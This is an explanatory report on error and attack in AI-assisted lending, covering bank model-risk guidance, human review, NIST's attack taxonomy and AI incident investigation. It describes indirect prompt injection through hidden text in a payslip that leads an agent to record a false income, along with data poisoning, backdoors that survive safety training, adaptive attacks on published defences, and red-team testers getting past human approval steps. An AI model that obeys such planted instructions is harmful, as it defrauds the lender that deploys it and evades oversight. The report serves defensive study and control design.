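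The missing records also affect the next model. If the software firm retrains on the lender's approved loans, the data will include few people with short histories, and those few will have had other strengths that got them past the cut-off. The new model may keep refusing other applicants with short histories, and there will be no repayment records to show that they would have repaid. Managers may even take the low default rate as proof that the refusals were right, although any lender can achieve a low default rate by refusing nearly everyone.

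The most direct remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random and record whether they repay. If the lender did this for 100 of them, about 64 would default and 36 would repay, at a net cost of roughly $156,000. The estimated default rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which is wide but far better than having no estimate. However, the lender would be giving loans to people it expects to default. It could limit its losses by making the loans small or by choosing only applicants who just missed the cut-off, though with the second option it would learn little about applicants further below the cut-off.

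Cheaper methods rest on stronger assumptions. The lender can check credit records to see whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who found a loan elsewhere may have been the safer ones. It can also use approved borrowers with similar files to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a technique credit analysts call reject inference. That works only if the two groups really are alike, which is doubtful whenever a loan officer acted on something that isn't in the file.

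### What US regulators expect of banks

The guidance US regulators issued in April 2026 is the closest thing American banks have to a common manual for finding such errors. Known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, it replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance around which banks had built much of their model checking. The agencies define model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may come from decisions people base on a model's output. They assess the size of that risk from the model's inherent risk, such as its complexity and the quality of its inputs, and from its purpose and how much business depends on it.

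This definition fits the 600 bad loans better than the 800 wrongful refusals. A default is plainly a financial loss, while the nurse's refusal shows up in the bank's accounts, if at all, only as lost profit. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 credit-scoring guidance at the same time, which had an appendix covering compliance as well as financial soundness. Fair-lending law still applies to refusals, but a bank that manages model risk only as a risk to its own money could overlook many wrongful ones.

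Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts. In the first, conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. This part is the most likely to catch the nurse's problem, because the validator can ask, without needing a repayment record, why a short history counts so heavily and how many such borrowers the firm had in its data.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. At the lender, a validator would check whether borrowers given a 5% risk of default by the model defaulted about 5% of the time. If the gaps are large or persistent, the model may need to be adjusted or replaced. This works well for approved loans, but refused applications have no outcome to analyse unless the lender has made trial approvals.

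Ongoing monitoring checks for a decline in performance as customers, products or markets change. Suppose a recession raises the share of applicants who would default from 20% to 30%, while the model still catches 70% of them and refuses 10% of good applicants. For every 10,000 applicants, it would approve 7,200 loans, of which 900 would default, so the default rate would rise from 7.7% to 12.5%. The lender might not see those defaults for months, but it could see at once that the share of applications refused had risen from 22% to 28%.

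Comparing new outputs with old ones can also reveal faults quickly. In Arkansas, software miscalculated the home-care hours of disabled people. Hoffmann notes that many recipients had their hours cut drastically although their needs had not changed since the previous year's assessment. Comparing the two years would have given officials a reason to inspect the calculation before anyone went to court.

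The agencies expect "effective challenge" in all of this work, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A junior analyst who finds the nurse's problem but cannot get a meeting with the head of lending lacks the standing to provide it. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 by the law firm Orrick, reports that effective challenge under SR 11-7 depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". The older guidance also covered separate reporting lines and validators' pay in detail. SR 26-2 puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on who reports to whom. Small teams may welcome that, but a validator whose bonus depends on lending volume has a reason to be lenient with the model, even if her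 methods are excellent.

Banks still need to validate the models they buy. The agencies accept that the software firm may refuse to hand over its code or training data, but they still advise banks to learn how a purchased model works and to monitor its results. The lender can do outcomes analysis on its own loans without seeing the code.

The agencies acknowledge that even careful validation can leave substantial risk, and they suggest that people who use a model's output supplement it with other information. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

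### The gap left for AI agents

That exclusion divides the lender's process awkwardly, because the agent supplies the scoring model's income figures. A validator checking the quality of the scoring model's inputs would have reason to examine the agent anyway, since a wrong income produces a wrong score however good the model is. But the guidance does not explain how to test an agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised it for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents by themselves.

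On 1 May 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for an assessment of whether the Fed's AI guidance was "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. In the meantime, she expected other risk-management practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI.

Bank examiners began asking questions about AI before any new document appeared. By June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) carried a Reuters report that regulators also wanted to know how banks limit their AI agents, who approves the agents' actions and whether the bank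 can audit their decisions. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree with what the OCC published soon afterwards.

On 4 November the OCC issued a supervisory framework for its examiners and announced it in a bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order that autumn made "super intelligence" the US government's official term for AI, so the term does not imply that a bank's software is more intelligent than its staff. In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft documents.

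The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. The Legal 500 article lists real-time credit decisions as an example in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting as an example in the tier below. The lender's agent could belong in either tier. It only copies figures, which sounds like assistance, but those figures feed an automatic decision that a loan officer rarely checks. An examiner might reasonably treat the whole process as a real-time credit decision.

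The OCC also recognises that validating these systems once may not be enough, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. An agent may read the same payslip differently on two occasions, and a supplier may change the underlying model without the bank noticing. The lender would therefore need to run each test document several times and repeat the tests after every update.

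The framework gives examiners better questions to ask, but it creates no requirements for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. It also does not bind other regulators. Steptoe adds that state bank supervisors published an AI framework for their own examiners in September 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which joined the other two agencies in issuing SR 26-2, has asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the request mentions agentic AI but is mostly about cybersecurity and technology risk. It is separate from the request on model risk and AI that the three agencies promised in April.

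### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Abstention, where a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, works for both of the lender's systems. The lender could automatically approve everyone who passes the strict cut-off and refuse everyone who fails the lenient one. Loan officers would decide the cases in between.

With the figures above, the lender would automatically approve 6,500 applications and refuse 1,400, and would refer 2,100. About 9% of the automatic decisions, or 700, would be wrong. The referred cases are harder, and the model would get one in three of them (another 700) wrong if it decided them at its current cut-off.

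The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the officers are. If they were wrong about 20% of the referred cases, they would make 420 errors and the overall error rate would fall from 14% to about 11%. If they were wrong about 40%, the overall rate would rise to more than 15%, despite the money spent on the officers' review. Referral also gives the lender a few repayment records it would otherwise lack, because the officers will approve some applicants whom the model would have refused.

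Reviewing referrals also takes time. At 20 minutes a file, 2,100 referrals a month would take 700 hours, the work of almost five full-time officers. A lender with only one officer to spare would have to refer a narrower range of scores, or the officer would have to approve files too quickly to read them. The OCC's framework treats large volumes of approvals as a weakness for this reason, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). A reviewer needs enough time and information, and the authority to stop or change a decision.

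More fundamentally, abstention catches only errors near the cut-off, and a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Of the 800 good applicants the model refuses, 400 score below even the lenient cut-off and would never reach an officer. The nurse may well be one of them, because a model that has learned to mark down short histories can give her a very low score.

The agent may have no useful score, since an income it invented looks exactly like one it copied. The lender would do better to refer files based on facts it can check, such as an unreadable page or a stated income that differs from the deposits on the bank statement by more than a tenth. Greenberg Traurig recommends that banks write testable rules for when a system must abstain or escalate. Such rules may also stop some forged files, though an attacker who knows them will try to make the documents agree.

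### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

A second opinion is useful only if the reviewer would notice that the first was wrong. The English-test case is discouraging on this point. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent somebody else to take the test, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS declared a flagged test invalid only if two members of staff agreed, and they rejected more than half of the tests. They classed all the other flagged tests as questionable, so no flagged candidate was fully cleared.

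If a fifth of the candidates had cheated and the software had flagged all of them, it must also have flagged about 96% of the honest candidates. A flag was therefore almost no evidence that a candidate had cheated. Anyone who looked at the total number of flags would have seen this immediately, but the reviewers were judging one recording at a time.

Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring bias probably influenced the reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. Anchoring bias is the tendency to start from the machine's answer and stay close to it. She infers this from the result. Lack of skill may also explain part of it, since it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices. Either way, requiring two signatures did little good when both reviewers knew that the software had already flagged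 the test.

More qualified people can also be swayed. After an appeal reduced one defendant's sentence, the judge admitted that the COMPAS score had influenced him to give a harsher one. Drivers who supervise a car's autopilot have a different problem, which is that people are bad at watching passively for long periods. US road-safety investigators also found many accidents in which the system handed back control less than a second before impact, too late for any driver to do much.

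Reviewers sometimes have good reasons of their own to agree with the machine. NarxCare, a US tool, gives doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids, and its maker presents the score as information rather than a decision. But many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some of those states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the scores closely, and some patients in severe pain have struggled to get medicine. The lender could create the same pressure if it disciplined officers for approving a loan that later defaulted but never for refusing a good applicant.

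The usual remedies have mixed results. According to research that Hoffmann cites, explanations of a model's output can strengthen a reviewer's bias. People who know little about AI tend to rely on it too much, while those who know more may distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate. Training alone is therefore unlikely to make the lender's officers good judges of the scoring model.

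The lender can at least measure how officers use the score. It could hide the score on some files until the officer has recorded a decision, then compare those decisions with ones made after seeing the score. It could also add test files with known errors and count how many the officers catch. The simplest check is to count how often officers overrule the model, a subject that SR 11-7 discussed in detail and, Orrick notes, SR 26-2 does not. If trial approvals suggested that about a third of refusals were wrong, officers who reversed only one refusal in a hundred would be following the score too closely. A higher rate would not show that they had reversed the right ones, so the lender would also need to check whether those applicants repaid.

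## Attacks and the controls that resist them

Ordinary errors happen by chance to applicants with unusual files, but an attacker searches for a weakness and exploits it repeatedly. The error rates that help the lender judge its scoring model are therefore a poor guide to how well its systems would withstand an attack. The lender has to decide which attackers it is planning for before it chooses controls.

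### What goes into a threat model

A threat model for the doctored payslip starts with the borrower's goal, a loan he would not have got honestly. He knew or guessed that software reads the uploads, and he could put anything in his own documents. He could not change his record at the credit bureau or see the scoring model's code.

An applicant controls his payslip but not his credit record, so the lender should be more suspicious of his stated income than of his repayment history.

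Other attackers need separate threat models. A rival who wants to copy the scoring model needs many scores but doesn't care whether any application succeeds. A dishonest employee at the software firm could tamper with the training data without uploading a payslip. Stripping hidden text from uploads would not hinder either of them.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, provides a common vocabulary for threat models. It treats predictive systems, such as the scoring model, separately from generative ones, such as the language model behind the agent. It classifies each attack by its stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

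Attacks occur either during training, when the model learns, or during deployment, when people use it. The attacker may aim to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation) or extract private information, which in this taxonomy includes details of the model itself. Generative systems have a further category, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

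An attacker's capabilities can include control over the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs, and the ability to send queries. For generative systems, NIST adds control over resources, such as documents and web pages that the model will read. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system; in a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as everyone else; grey-box attacks lie in between.

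| Attack on the lender | Stage | Goal | What the attacker controls | Knowledge he might need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a payslip | Deployment | Integrity | A document that the agent reads | Very little |
| False repayment records | Training | Integrity | Part of the training data | Some idea of how the model learns |
| A backdoor in a purchased model | Training | Integrity | The model | Full |
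| Thousands of trial applications to copy the scoring model | Deployment | Privacy | Only his own queries | Very little |
| A document that sets the agent an endless task | Deployment | Availability | A document that the agent reads | Very little |

The taxonomy leaves out inaccuracy and other failures that occur without an attacker, as well as conventional hacking of the computers that run a model. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a talk on the same work, divides AI risks into "inherent" and "adversarial". The inherent risks include errors and hallucinations, but also security flaws in the underlying platform. If a thief broke into the lender's server through an unpatched program, the flaw would be an inherent risk and the break-in an adversarial one.

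### How the main attacks work

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. A classifier in effect draws a boundary between the inputs it accepts and those it rejects, and the attacker looks for a small change that moves an input across it. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate the most effective change. Without that knowledge, the attacker can submit variants and see which ones bring the answer closer to the desired one, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. The attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model, because an input that works against one model often works against another.

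Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector was uncertain about, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

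Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the model's training data. The aim may be to make the whole model useless, to change its answers about a few chosen cases, or to install a backdoor, a hidden pattern that produces the attacker's chosen answer whenever it appears. At the lender, a fraud ring might build up good repayment records that share some detail, so that the next scoring model learns to give high scores to anyone with that detail. Vassilev mentions some models that failed after attackers had poisoned about 0.001% of the data. If the lender's model were as sensitive, the ring would need about 100 records in a set of ten million.

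Systems that keep learning from public input are especially exposed to attack. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day, after users had trained it to post offensive messages. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let their later messages through.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victim obtains from others, such as a dataset, a program or a finished model. Many AI projects start from someone else's model, and researchers have shown that a backdoor can survive further training by the new owner and additional safety training. Model files in some formats can also run hidden programs when opened. The lender is exposed through both of its suppliers and would probably not notice an attack in ordinary use.

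Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form changes the commands a database carries out. They call an injection direct if the system's user types it and indirect if a third party plants it in material the model will read. The doctored payslip was an indirect injection because the lender was the agent's user and the borrower was a third party.

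### Average accuracy and the worst case

An accuracy test measures how a system performs on cases as they normally arrive. Let P(x) be the share of ordinary files that look like x, and L(x) the loss from the system's answer to x. The expected loss over ordinary files is

ordinary loss = Σ P(x) × L(x).

An attacker doesn't draw his file at random. If R(x) is the set of all versions of file x that he could submit, he will choose the one that does the most damage, and the expected loss becomes

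worst-case loss = Σ P(x) × max L(x′), for x′ in R(x).

The threat model determines R(x), which includes a payslip with any text the borrower chooses to add, but not a credit record with his missed payments removed.

Suppose a dishonest applicant could word a hidden instruction in 100 ways, and the lender's AI agent would obey only one of them. Obeying it would cost the lender $3,000. The average loss over the 100 versions is $30, but an applicant who finds the one that works causes the full $3,000 loss. Honest applicants submit none of these versions, so a test on ordinary files would show no loss from this weakness.

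Average accuracy hardly changes even after attacks begin. The lender checked 400 files and estimated the agent's error rate at 1.5%. If 20 of the month's 10,000 applications were successful forgeries, those loans would cost the lender $60,000, but accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, from 98.5% to 98.3%. A 400-file check could not detect so small a change.

An attacker can find the damaging version by trial and error. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

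1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attacker whose attempts each have a 1% success rate has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% in 300. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem, and these figures support that description.

However, real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on this model from the AI company Anthropic succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) If the attempts had been independent, the figure for 100 would have been about 99%. Attacks probably succeeded early on some tasks and nearly always failed on others. The formula can therefore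 overstate one attacker's chances. It also doesn't account for what happens after a success, when the attacker may reuse the successful version or sell it to others.

### Where attacks and errors overlap

Many attacks deliberately trigger a mistake that the system would sometimes make anyway. Suppose the agent reads an annual salary as a monthly one whenever a payslip has a certain unusual layout. This is an occasional model error if one honest applicant a month has such a payslip, but it becomes fifty attacks if fifty people copy the layout on purpose. The same fault in the agent causes every misreading, so one repair would stop them all. Investigators would have to determine whether fifty similar payslips came from fraudsters or from an employer's new payroll software.

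Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result does not show that an attacker could find the prompt quickly or cheaply, so making the behaviour rarer may still deter people with little time or money.

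Some attacks don't depend on an existing mistake. An attacker who installs a backdoor creates a new fault, which a legitimate file would almost never trigger.

In 2019 researchers argued over how closely adversarial attacks are related to ordinary model error, using image classifiers that changed their answers after alterations too small for people to see. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) connected these failures with the ordinary mistakes classifiers make when random noise is added to pictures. A picture can vary in thousands of ways at once, so even a low error rate in noise implies that most pictures have a very similar version that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker can search for that version, though random noise seldom produces it.

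Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*: models rely partly on patterns that help to predict the answer, but that people don't notice and attackers can easily change. To test this, they altered pictures so that a model mistook a dog for a cat, for example, and labelled each picture with the model's wrong answer. They then trained a new model only on these apparently mislabelled pictures. It recognised unaltered pictures far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats.

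Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* that he could also construct adversarial images that carried no such information, so each explanation may be right for some cases.

In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still called reliance on fragile features only a possible explanation. They also cite a finding that extends the argument to poisoning: without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. A defender looking for suspicious patterns may therefore remove useful ones, or mistake a backdoor for a useful one and leave it in place.

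### What robustness costs

An optional box for a second phone number could be a fragile feature in the lender's scoring model. Suppose honest applicants who fill it in repay slightly more often than those who leave it blank. The box then helps the model predict repayment, but once the pattern becomes known, anybody can fill it in. Removing the box would make the model harder to manipulate but less accurate about honest applicants.

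Suppose the change raised the cost of ordinary errors from $260 to $270 per applicant. With 10,000 applications a month, the lender would pay an extra $100,000. If each default costs $3,000, the change would pay for itself only if it prevented at least 34 fraudulent loans a month.

Adversarial training, one of the best-supported defences against evasion, has the same kind of drawback. Developers generate altered inputs during training and teach the model the correct answer to each. The resulting model is harder to fool but usually less accurate on unaltered inputs, and training it takes more computing power. Randomised smoothing, another defence, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's most common answer. Developers can prove that no sufficiently small change to the input will alter the result, but this method also tends to reduce accuracy. Because the proof covers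 only small changes, it would do little to protect a lender whose agent had recorded four times an applicant's real income.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that a system designed mainly to resist attack may also treat groups less fairly. Sometimes one version of a model is more accurate than another and just as robust, so the lender can gain accuracy without losing robustness. Once no such improvement is left, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness, and that depends on how many attackers the lender expects.

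### Matching controls to attack routes

| Attack route | Controls that fit | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Least privilege; separation of instructions from untrusted content | The agent can open only the application in hand, and a model without tools reads the payslip |
| Forged documents | Source verification | The employer or the applicant's bank confirms the income |
| Poisoned data and tampered models | Source verification | Staff check where each file came from and whether anybody has changed it |
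| Evasion and model stealing | Rate limits | Each person may submit only a few applications a month |
| Any of these | Adversarial testing | Staff or hired testers attack the system before criminals do |

Least privilege means giving a system only the access that its task requires. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing applications on the assumption that a language model exposed to attackers can and will produce malicious output. The lender's agent does not need to open other people's files or write to addresses outside the application. It does need to enter an income, and the borrower exploited only that permission, so least privilege would not have prevented the payslip loan. But it could stop a similar trick from exposing every customer's bank statements.

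Developers can separate instructions from untrusted content weakly or strongly. A weak method marks off a document's text and tells the model not to obey anything in it, which still relies on the model to comply. For stronger separation, the lender could give the payslip to a language model that has no access to email or files and can return only a number. Ordinary software would then enter that number in the application. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that blocks indirect prompt injection through information-flow control. This technique generally tracks which data came from untrusted sources and prevents them from influencing certain actions. However, even strict separation would let a false income through, because it is still a number in the right format.

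Source verification counters a false income figure by getting the figure from someone the applicant doesn't control. Publishers of datasets and models can post a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The lender recalculates the code after downloading the file, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed. A match doesn't show that the publisher was honest. Vassilev considers it meaningless to scan a model's internal numbers for signs of how the model will behave, but scanning the file for hidden programs is still worthwhile.

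Rate limits reduce n, the number of tries, in the formula for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the lender allows three uploads per applicant, an attacker has a 3% chance of success. With forty false identities he would have 120 attempts and a 70% chance, so the limit depends on good identity checks. He may not need to practise on the lender, because the agent runs on a general-purpose model that anybody can rent. He can experiment on that model and upload only the version that worked.

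### How well current defences perform

Adversarial testing can mislead if the testers use only known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had kept attackers' success rates near zero in their developers' own tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

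Two of the 12 defences are designed to separate instructions from content. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept improving its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human contestants made 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

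Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a lender would combine several. Their results therefore don't predict how often a typical fraudster would succeed, but they do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of security.

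Public competitions offer a larger but less controlled test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

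The newest detailed figures come from developers. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Opus 5 against attackers who refine their attacks. The table shows the results when the model reasoned at length before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
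| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in almost a third of the scenarios. A manager who saw only the success rate per attempt would underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve. The safeguards in the first two rows are probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. For browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both the probes and the classifier.

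No attack succeeded against the fully protected browser in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the tasks such an agent meets, this result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding on about 2% of tasks. Success rates also varied widely between models on a benchmark built from competition attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the most robust model from another company) and 43.9% against Luna (a version of OpenAI's GPT 5.6).

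Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the coding attacker had practised on earlier models, not Opus 5. In other respects the tests were harder than real life, because the attackers had practised on the test scenarios. A criminal usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and risks detection with each failed attempt.

An agent's setting can affect its resistance to attack as much as the model does. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, all 200 attempts to attack the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When that model operated a graphical interface, the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The lender should therefore test the agent with its own documents and permissions rather than rely on a supplier's score.

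Agents that browse the web need more independent testing. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that tests of these agents' defences against adaptive attackers are still limited in scope. In the paper's own tests, attackers get up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests, based on Opus 5's good browser results, that Anthropic may have solved the problem in browsers, but it also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

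NIST's position is closer to OpenAI's. Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and Vassilev and colleagues call the design of mitigations "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Defenders adopt most mitigations because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Detecting attacks is, in theory, as hard as building a model that resists them. Testing before deployment is still useful because it can close many routes of attack and increase the effort an attacker needs. For high-stakes uses, Vassilev and colleagues advise organisations to consider measures beyond testing. The lender could, for example, cap any loan that relies on unverified income.

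### What changed in deployed agents

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, has spent a year testing agents that were already in use. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven failure modes to the taxonomy the company had published the year before:

- Supply-chain compromise, in which a tool or template from outside brings harmful instructions written in plain language.
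- Goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another end.
- Escalation of trust between agents, in which one agent accepts another's false claim about its identity or permissions.
- Visual attacks on agents that operate a screen.
- Contamination of a session, in which material planted early on distorts later steps.
- Abuse of plug-ins and of the protocols that connect agents to tools.
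- Disclosure of an agent's internal design.

External text remained the testers' most reliable means of attack. They often combined it with memory poisoning, where an injected instruction enters the notes an agent keeps for later use. One successful attempt can then affect many sessions, which makes even a low success rate more dangerous. Contaminated sessions were hard to detect because no single step looked abnormal. Testers could often learn how an agent worked just by asking it, which moved them from black-box towards white-box knowledge. They also got past human approval steps very often.

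Microsoft gives no counts of how often these methods worked, only descriptions such as "high frequency". Its testers are specialists, so their findings show what an attacker could do more than what criminals commonly do. Events outside the company suggest that the danger extends beyond tests. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, appeared in January 2026, and people soon found 336 malicious plug-ins in its marketplace, including some disguised as trading software to steal passwords.

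Microsoft now advises organisations to list every tool, plug-in and prompt template that an agent uses, and to review the tools' plain-language descriptions as carefully as code. It also recommends limiting how much outside material can build up in a session. The lender could do this by starting a new session for each application and deleting the agent's notes afterwards, so that an instruction hidden in one payslip could not affect the next applicant's file.

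## Finding out whether an error or an attack caused a wrong decision

If an application file shows four times a borrower's real income, the cause could be a hidden instruction, a smudged scan, a year-to-date total on an April payslip that the agent took for one month's pay, or a clerk's typing mistake. Investigators can't tell which from the figure alone, so they have to trace it back through everything the system read. The agent may also behave differently when they give it the same payslip again.

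In a 2026 post on incident response, Microsoft described how language model failures differ from those of ordinary software. A conventional program produces the same bad output from the same input until somebody repairs the defect, whereas a language model may answer the same prompt harmlessly the next day. The cause may also be a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and user input rather than a single defect. Microsoft advises organisations to accept that an investigation may only narrow down the contributing factors.

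Some of the variation comes from how suppliers run their models. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that a hosted model's answers can vary even when the customer sets its randomness to zero, because rounding in the calculations depends on how many requests the supplier processes together. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed seed, the number that starts its random choices, can repeat its answers exactly. The lender cannot count on this because it rents its language model. Its scoring model is simpler and should return the same score whenever the lender enters the same figures into the same version.

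### What a wrong classification costs

If staff conclude that the model misread the payslip by accident, they will correct the income and perhaps ask applicants for sharper scans. The borrower, or anyone he tells, can still use the same trick.

Mistaking a model error for an attack leaves the model unrepaired and may harm an innocent customer. If the agent misreads an unusual payslip from an employer's new payroll software and the lender treats the payslip as fraud, the lender may close an honest applicant's account while the agent keeps misreading his colleagues' payslips.

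*Responding to AI Incidents*, a slide deck from the law firm Mayer Brown, divides incidents into attacks on AI, misuse of AI or data, and AI failures. The category determines which staff respond, which plan they follow and which legal duties apply, including reporting deadlines. But the firm expects companies to have trouble telling malicious activity from unexpected results. The lender should therefore allow "undetermined" as a classification, so that security staff and model validators can both work on a case before its cause is known.

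### Preserving the evidence

An investigation can follow six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Reconstruct everything the system read.
3. List the rival causes.
4. Run replay tests, which repeat the decision many times with one suspected cause removed.
5. Trace where the suspect input came from and who gained by it.
6. State how confident the investigators are in each conclusion.

Guidance differs on whether to preserve evidence before containing an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, says in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) that responders should make forensic copies before containment and then document who handles the evidence. Microsoft puts containment first and runs the investigation alongside it.

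The lender can avoid most of this conflict by suspending automatic approvals, which stops further losses without altering any evidence, and having staff copy the files and logs in the meantime. Clearing the agent's memory or returning to an earlier model might also stop an attack, but either could destroy evidence, so the lender should make the copies first.

### What a decision record must hold

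A decision record stores the inputs, versions, outputs, actions and approvals needed to reconstruct a decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used, and matches each item to the causes it could reveal. CoSAI's list of log fields includes the time, the identity of the user or machine, the prompt, the output, the model version and the tools the agent called. The table adapts both lists to the lender and adds the officer's approval.

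| What to keep | At the lender | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | The uploaded files, unaltered, and the credit record as it stood that day | Whether somebody planted text or the data were wrong |
| Instructions | The agent's system prompt, meaning its standing instructions from the lender | Whether the lender's own wording misled the agent |
| Versions and settings | Both models, the surrounding software, the cut-off and any random seed | Whether an update changed the result, and what a replay must restore |
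| Raw outputs | The income recorded, the score and any reasoning text | Where the wrong figure first appeared |
| Actions | Every email, file change and tool error | What the agent did and whether a tool failed |
| Approvals | The loan officer's name, decision and the information on screen | Whether a person could have caught the mistake |
| Identities and times | The uploading account, session number and timestamps | Who supplied each input and which records belong together |

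The lender must keep the original payslip file, because a printout would not show the white text. CoSAI stresses keeping the model's raw outputs because running the model again may not reproduce them. The reasoning text that some models write before acting can also help, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the reasoning behind the model's answer.

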